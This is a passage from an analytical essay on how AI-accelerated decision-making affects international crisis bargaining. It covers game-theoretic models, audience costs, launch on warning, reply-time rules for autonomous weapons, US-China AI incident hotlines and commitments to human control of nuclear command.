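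| Time between offers | Discount factor | Is peaceful bargaining possible for both types? |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.23 | No |
| One day | 0.90 | Yes |
| One hour | 0.996 | Yes |

With two weeks between offers, the satisfied state must choose between offering 40% of the territory, which both types of opponent would accept, and 30%, which only the less determined type would accept. It does better by offering 30% if it thinks the chance of facing the more determined type is below 25%. If that chance is 20%, it runs a one in five risk of war to keep another tenth of the territory.

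This leader would wait at most about six and a half days for a counteroffer, so if diplomats can already reply within a day, cutting the wait to an hour does not affect whether peaceful bargaining is possible. AI would help more if the leader were in a greater hurry. If fear of losing power or his missiles made him discount the future by half every six hours, a counteroffer would have to come within six hours.

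Patience makes a peaceful outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. At every level of patience, the model also has equilibria (combinations of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) with a risk of war. The peaceful outcome can also require large concessions from the satisfied state. In the example with daily offers, it gives up 64% of the territory if it is at least as patient as its rival, and it would rather make a low offer and risk war. Leventoğlu and Tarar still consider peace more plausible when patience is high, because the determined type would then fight only if it expected to gain nothing from later deals.

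Governments have settled some crises after several offers. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the entire French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco, but it settled for considerably less without going to war. Talks among six countries on North Korea's nuclear programme began in 2003 and produced an agreement in February 2007. These cases show that a refusal need not lead to war, but they don't show that faster offers would have helped.

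AI could also make leaders less patient. Leventoğlu and Tarar note that a state has a reason to attack early if its rival is mobilising or finding new allies, although they leave this out of their model. Suppose AI lets the rival prepare ten times as fast, so that the value of waiting also falls ten times as fast. If offers also come ten times as often, the discount factor between one offer and the next stays at 0.90. But if leaders still need a day to approve each offer, even when advisors can write a good one in seconds, the discount factor falls to 0.35, peaceful bargaining is no longer possible for both types, and war becomes more likely.

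Powell (2006) traces some wars to the difficulty of making binding commitments during large, rapid shifts in power. A state that will be much stronger next month can promise today not to exploit its advantage, but its rival has little reason to believe it, and exchanging more offers does not solve this problem.

### Before the public takes sides

Fast exchanges have a clearer advantage early in a crisis, before leaders have committed themselves in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political damage from retreating publicly, and these rise as the confrontation continues. *The Watchful Eye* (Slantchev 2004) explains that both leaders may escalate to make their threats believable, until neither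 is willing to retreat and war becomes certain.

Suppose a war would do a leader 20 units of political harm, and the harm from backing down grows by 2 units a day. After ten days, backing down would be as bad for him as war, and after that he would rather fight. If the two sides' AI advisors found acceptable terms on the first day, he would avoid most of that harm. If they found them in secret, he might avoid all of it. The Americans could have sought terms in secret during the week in October 1962 when they deliberated privately, but they did not approach Khrushchev.

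The ten days could also shrink. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) describes audience costs as rising with the amount of escalation, which can differ over the same number of days. If leaders make ten times as many public threats a day, this leader might reach the point of no return after one day.

In Özyurt's version of the model, some leaders never back down, and the others are most likely to do so early. For two similar states, the chance that one of them backs down by time *t* if the other holds out is:

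1 − *v* / (*v* + *at*)

Here *v* is the value of what the states are fighting over and *a* is the rate at which audience costs grow. If *v* is 20 and each state is probably willing to back down, the chance of backing down is 50% by the time audience costs reach 20. The chance is the same whether costs take ten days or one day to reach that level, because leaders in the model give way ten times as fast when costs grow ten times as fast. Real leaders may need three days to arrange a retreat, and a crisis that gives them only one would make backing down less likely.

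Political scientists disagree about how large audience costs are. Fearon assumes that citizens punish a leader for backing down, but Slantchev objects that they might be glad he avoided a war. According to Özyurt, historical studies find that leaders seldom use public threats to commit themselves. The first President Bush threatened Saddam Hussein explicitly before the 1991 Gulf War, but he and President Clinton were deliberately vague about Bosnia. By contrast, Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimate that a president who backs down after a threat can lose so much approval that he would rather fight a war he will not win. If so, a leader might start a war even if he knew from an accurate AI advisor that he would not win it.

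### Which actions come before the end

Data on past crises show which actions tend to come shortly before a crisis ends. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) used written accounts of 475 crises from the International Crisis Behavior Project. Experts and a language model identified what each government did in each sentence. The researchers then trained a program to predict how much of an account remained, based on which of 140 kinds of behaviour and detail had already appeared and how recently.

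| More of the crisis tended to remain after | Less of the crisis tended to remain after |
|---|---|
| Ultimatums and broken-off negotiations | Offers without conditions |
| Mobilisations and weapons tests | Acceptances, and even rejections |
| New military alliances | Mediation |
| Changes of political leadership | Withdrawals, surrenders and intense fighting |

The results for offers and rejections fit the idea that exchanges help, since the other side can learn something about possible terms even from a clear refusal. The results for mobilisation are less encouraging for governments that want to show resolve quickly. If mobilisation worked as an expensive signal that persuaded rivals to give way, it should often come near the end of a crisis, but it usually came while the crisis was still building up. Fighting often came near the end, perhaps because it showed who was likely to win, so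 crises that ended quickly did not necessarily end peacefully.

Douglass and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Mediators may arrive when both sides are already looking for a way out, and governments probably mobilise in the crises that are hardest to settle. The study also measured the length of each crisis in sentences instead of days, with a median of 13. An exchange of letters that took a month could therefore count the same as one that took an afternoon. The data suggest which actions accompany a settlement but cannot show whether taking those actions faster brings it closer.

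### Allies, opponents and saving face

A government may need others' consent even to terms it finds acceptable. Kennedy avoided a public argument with his NATO allies by keeping the deal over the missiles in Turkey secret. An AI advisor could draft a message to every ally within a minute, but each allied cabinet would still have to meet, and if one objected, the others might have to review the draft again. If this took two days, the government would miss a 36-hour deadline even if the advisors found terms in an hour.

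Consultation can also restrain a government that wants to fight. Beardsley and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to stay non-violent when the adversary's allies and citizens oppose disproportionate escalation. Allies and citizens can have this effect only if they learn what is happening before the government acts. But a longer consultation also gives opponents of a compromise more time to organise, so a leader may prefer to present a finished deal.

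A leader who backs down has to explain himself at home. Slantchev argues that rational citizens would punish him only if they thought they would have opposed his decision had they known what he knew. But they don't know what he knew, and much of it may be secret. An opposition party that wants power has a reason to dispute his account, so citizens depend partly on a free press to check it. AI could help reporters examine the evidence sooner, but people still have to read the reports and decide whom to believe.

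The public may also want to know whether the peace will last. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) argues that a country may accept a large audience cost only if it expects a stable peace in return. That requires trust in the rival's promises, and a show of strength can undermine that trust. Beardsley and colleagues note that quick violence may make a government's threats more believable but its promises less so. Each side can build trust by keeping a small promise, such as withdrawing a few ships, before it makes a larger one. The two sides' AI advisors can agree on the whole sequence in minutes, but neither government will know that the other has kept its word until the ships have moved.

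A leader who backs down also wants to be able to give a reason other than fear. In 1962 the UN secretary-general's appeal gave Khrushchev one for holding back his ships. AI advisors could search for terms that each leader can call a success. Their governments might have to ask for this explicitly, since the models in Payne's nuclear tournament never chose to make a concession. Timing also matters. If a leader withdraws his forces ten minutes after an ultimatum, everyone will assume the ultimatum was the reason. If he waits a week, he can point to a mediator's proposal, a vote or a promise from the other side.

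## Ways to keep time for decision

A leader who wants to withdraw without seeming to obey an ultimatum can wait a week only if nothing forces him to act sooner. Governments can protect that week by postponing the deadline, slowing the moves that lead up to it, getting messages through faster, or using the remaining time better. They can take some of these measures alone, but others work only while the rival complies, and a rival has the strongest reason to cheat when it expects war soon.

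### Pushing the deadline back

A government can wait until after a surprise attack to decide whether to fire its missiles, unless the attack would destroy them. Since 1998, for example, Britain has normally kept its patrolling missile submarine at several days' notice to fire, even though a long-range missile could reach London within half an hour. An attacker probably could not find the submarine, so a late reply would do as much damage as a prompt one.

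Suppose a leader's sensors report an attack, and let *r* be the chance that it is real. If she fires at once and the alarm is false, she has started a nuclear war, with harm *M*. If she waits and the attack is real, she suffers an extra loss *L*, mainly the weapons she could have used but no longer has. Firing at once is better only if:

*r* > *M* / (*M* + *L*)

With invented values of 100 for both *M* and *L*, she should fire once *r* passes 50%. If most of her weapons would survive, so that *L* is only 5, the threshold rises to about 95%. In the earlier example of a warning system in a severe crisis, an alarm had about a 92% chance of being real. The leader with exposed missiles would fire on that alarm, and the leader with hidden ones would wait for more evidence. (Someone who sees no point in retaliation would set *L* near zero and never fire on a warning.)

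States can build missile submarines without relying on an agreement that a rival could break, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all have them. A rival can still weaken the protection they give by tracking them better or by using a cyberattack to cut them off from their leaders. States with few missiles and no quiet submarines cannot get the same protection quickly, and they would feel the most pressure from a fast rival.

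Governments could also plan never to fire on sensor reports alone. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, argued for this, but the United States and Russia both keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing while an enemy's missiles are still in flight. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch on warning, without giving it up. A rival could not verify a promise to give it up, because war plans are secret and leaders can change them quickly. Still, a state whose forces would survive a first strike benefits from giving up the option even if its rival keeps it, because a faulty sensor can no longer lead it into a war. A state with vulnerable missiles would risk losing its ability to retaliate, and might well break the promise in a crisis.

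Storing warheads away from their missiles is a stricter version, and inspectors could check it. But if one side began putting warheads back on its missiles during a crisis, the other would feel it had to do the same, and each would seem to the other to be preparing to attack.

The choice of a first move can also push the deadline back. Alexander George, who described how Kennedy divided one large decision into several small ones, concluded from such cases that leaders should build pauses into military operations and pace them so that the opponent has time to read the signals, think and reply. He added that they should avoid moves that look like the start of a large attack, because these could drive the opponent to strike first. George recognised that this advice conflicts with military logic, which favours fast and massive force.

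Each side should leave enough time between its moves for the other side's leaders to decide how to respond. If AI lets a navy plan its next interception in ten minutes, but the rival cabinet needs a day to discuss the last one, the navy should wait a day. Governments have followed this principle case by case, and no treaty requires it. A side can gain by ignoring it if its first move is hard to reverse, for example by seizing an island before the rival has finished deliberating.

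### When it is safe to be slow

Suppose a rival needs 12 hours to seize that island and dig in. A government that takes 24 hours to decide will face a finished occupation, which will take a larger battle to undo. If the rival needs 72 hours, the same government will still have two days left to act. Being slow is therefore fairly safe if the rival cannot finish anything lasting before the reply comes, or if a late reply would hurt the rival as much as an early one, as with Britain's submarine.

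A government can make it safer to decide slowly by separating defence from attack. Troops can have orders to defend themselves at once, and a missile-defence system can shoot down incoming missiles, while the leaders must approve any strike on the rival's territory. This separation is hard to maintain when the best defence is an attack, for example if the only way to stop a swarm of drones is to hit the ship that launches them.

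The rival also has to understand the arrangement, or it may mistake slowness for weakness. In the Taiwan wargame, the players on the Chinese side took GPT-4's caution to mean that the United States lacked commitment, and they invaded two islands.

### Pauses, reply times and automatic halts

Agreed waiting periods have a long and mostly discouraging history. In 1913 and 1914 the US secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, signed treaties with about thirty countries in which both sides promised not to go to war until a commission had investigated their dispute, which could take a year. Germany declined to sign one. According to James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, the Germans saw their readiness for a sudden attack as their greatest asset in war, and feared that Britain, France and Russia would ask for the same promise.

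After the First World War, members of the League of Nations promised not to go to war until three months after an arbitration award or a report by the League's Council. Italy broke that promise when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The League condemned the invasion and imposed economic sanctions, but Italy still conquered the country.

The side that is readier to fight loses more from a waiting rule, so it is less likely to sign or keep one. If AI gives one government a large lead in readiness, that government will like such rules even less. Pauses are easier to agree on when neither side can use them to get ahead. In 1962 Kennedy refused a pause that would have let work on the missile sites continue, but he accepted a shorter arrangement that only kept ships apart.

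Governments could write a minimum reply time into the software of automated weapons. Drones patrolling a disputed strait might have to wait an hour before responding to a hostile act, unless a weapon was already heading for them. Nine replies would then take nine hours instead of nine minutes, giving leaders a fair chance of noticing the exchange. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a related measure, an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea.

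A side that broke a one-hour reply rule would get one unanswered strike before its rival stopped observing the rule too. The gain would be small if the strike sank a drone, but an hour is a very long time to wait if it disabled the rival's radars. A reply rule is therefore safest for weapons that cannot do decisive damage. No pair of rivals appears to have adopted one. Broader negotiations have also made little progress. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, countries agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

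An automatic halt stops a series of attacks once it passes a limit. The five-second trading halt during the 2010 flash crash worked because a single exchange ran the market. Two states have no shared operator, so each would have to install its own halt. Their systems might stop attacking after five rounds, keep defending themselves, and alert a commander.

Markets also show why it matters where the limit is set. In January 2016 Chinese regulators introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Many traders apparently rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, which brought the halt closer. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulators suspended it. Similarly, if two navies knew that all firing would stop after the fifth exchange, each would have a reason to strike hard in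 the fifth. Limiting the strength of each reply would remove much of that incentive.

A government can install a halt without its rival's consent, since one side's restraint can be enough to stop an escalation loop from growing. But an opponent could deliberately trigger a predictable halt and move its forces while the halt lasts. Keeping defences active limits what the opponent can gain, and commanders could vary the length of the halt to make it harder to plan around.

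### Hotlines, from teletype to AI incidents

Sending messages faster gives leaders more time to decide without requiring either side to hold back. In 1962, Khrushchev's long private letter took about half a day to reach Washington. The following year, the US and Soviet governments set up a hotline that sent text by teletype. Text was easier to translate accurately than speech on a bad line, and it gave the recipient time to think before answering.

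During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow the aircraft's purpose. He gave up nothing by sending the message, and it removed a possible reason for alarm. Neither side gains much from shutting down such a line, but either can lie on it or refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

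Advocates of AI hotlines, including Christian Ruhl in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), want a similar link for accidents involving AI. A Chinese expert featured in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that a government could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement between the United States and China unrealistic and suggests narrow steps, such as incident communication and exercises in which both sides work through the same scenario, together or in parallel.

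During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same agreement using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

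The AI channel was still vague two months later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But neither government had said publicly who would receive the alerts or what the recipients would do next. Those details determine how much time the channel saves, because a warning that reaches a trade official on a Friday night may not help a drone commander who has ten minutes to decide.

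Even a prompt warning that a drone fired by mistake may not persuade the country it hit, because a government that meant to fire and wants to delay the reply will also claim a malfunction. The victim needs evidence that an attacker would be reluctant to fake, such as the recall of every other drone of that type. The chance to agree on what that evidence should be is a good reason for the two sides to start talking before an accident.

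In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' existing talks about military encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. But the maritime talks have also been fragile. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A government that suspends talks to show displeasure will be most tempted to do so when a crisis begins.

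The official US-China dialogue on AI has had long gaps too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the previous round took place in May 2024. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the 2024 meeting stalled, and they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. They favour a modest exchange of good practice over something like an arms-control treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also stress regular talks in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working during a conflict.

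Regular exercises would also let each government measure how long the other takes to answer a message at three in the morning, and set its own reply times accordingly.

### Human control with ten seconds to spare

Promises about AI in military decisions have mostly been about who decides. The agreement on human control that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but in November 2026 Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to conventional war. After the two met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that neither country should start a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's summary on television is weak evidence of what the two governments think they have promised, and he did not explain how either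 would check on the other.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a more formal text, the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that states maintain human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. The United Nations record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

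The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution did not imply support for letting machines launch missiles. The American delegation complained that one of two resolutions on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. Still, a government that rejects even a non-binding demand is unlikely to accept inspectors in its command centres.

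None of these commitments sets a minimum time. At 250 words a minute, someone with ten seconds can read about 40 words, enough for a recommendation but not for the reasons behind it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if AI had shortened decision time so much that people had to rely on it to keep up. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports similar worries about conventional war. At the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, in June 2026, many delegates warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed judgement.

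Having a human with ten seconds to decide is better than having no human. She can refuse, and Stanislav Petrov did not need a long report to doubt his computer in 1983. Requiring her approval for every move also limits the exchange to her speed. But at ten seconds per approval, the growing loop in the earlier example would still reach ten times its starting strength in about a minute and a half. A promise of human approval does not guarantee time to think, which has to come from other measures, such as forces that can survive an attack or an agreed minimum delay.

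The word "major" in the Trump–Xi version also leaves a gap. A flash war could start with many small automated clashes, none of which counts as a major operation. The human would join only once a clash was large enough to qualify, when the exchange was already well under way.

Human review is harder to enforce than most arms control limits, because satellites cannot show whether an officer reads a recommendation before approving it. A government whose forces would survive an attack gains little by cheating, but one that fears losing its forces within minutes might automate the decision secretly, or even openly if it wants to make a threat more believable.

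The next chance to fill these gaps may be a dialogue on nuclear risks that the United States, China and Russia announced on 19 November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement had no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. Earlier talks ended over other disputes. China chose not to follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and the United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

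### Better use of the time that is left

A government can also check its own systems before a crisis, whatever its rivals do. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of nuclear weapons and related systems that looks for ways the weapons could be used accidentally, inadvertently or without authorisation. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take AI into account.

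She argues that AI may undermine several assumptions behind the older reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that testing can establish whether they work, and that human judgement remains central. She adds that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, so a review that examined only the launch system would miss much of AI's influence. An analyst's chatbot may have no direct connection to any missile and still affect what a leader believes, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

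A review could measure decision time directly by running a false alarm through the whole chain and recording how many minutes the president has left to decide. It could also record who checked each AI output and whether anyone could have stopped the process. A rival cannot gain by breaking its word, because each side reviews its own systems. Keeping the results current would be harder, because developers would probably replace the AI model several times during a two-year review. Reviewers would have to repeat the main tests after each update.

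During a crisis, leaders can ask an AI advisor how long each option stays open and what they could not undo after choosing it. This fits the recommendation in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, where experts who considered a crisis like the one over Cuba want AI to complement human judgement without replacing it. The following table shows what such advice might have looked like on the evening of Tuesday 16 October 1962, based on what Kennedy's advisers knew or could have worked out.

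| Option | How long it stays open | What leaders could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | No final order needed before Friday; possible later, at growing risk | The deaths, and any Soviet reply |
| Blockade | Weeks, though it does not remove missiles already in Cuba | Little, unless a ship sinks |
| Private message to Khrushchev | Any day | The secrecy of the American discovery |
| More photographs | Any day, if the skies are clear | The time lost while crews finish the missile sites |

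Kennedy could have seen at a glance that he had until Friday. He could also have seen that a private message, which looks like the mildest option, would end the secrecy that gave him time to think.

Such a table can mislead when the rival controls the timing. If a newspaper or a Soviet diplomat had discovered what the Americans knew, the secret week would have ended at once. The advisor should therefore give a range and say what each estimate is based on. People also tend to rush to take an option that is about to expire, so an official who favours a strike has a reason to make its deadline look close. For each deadline, leaders should ask who set it and whether a message, a delay or a small concession could move it.
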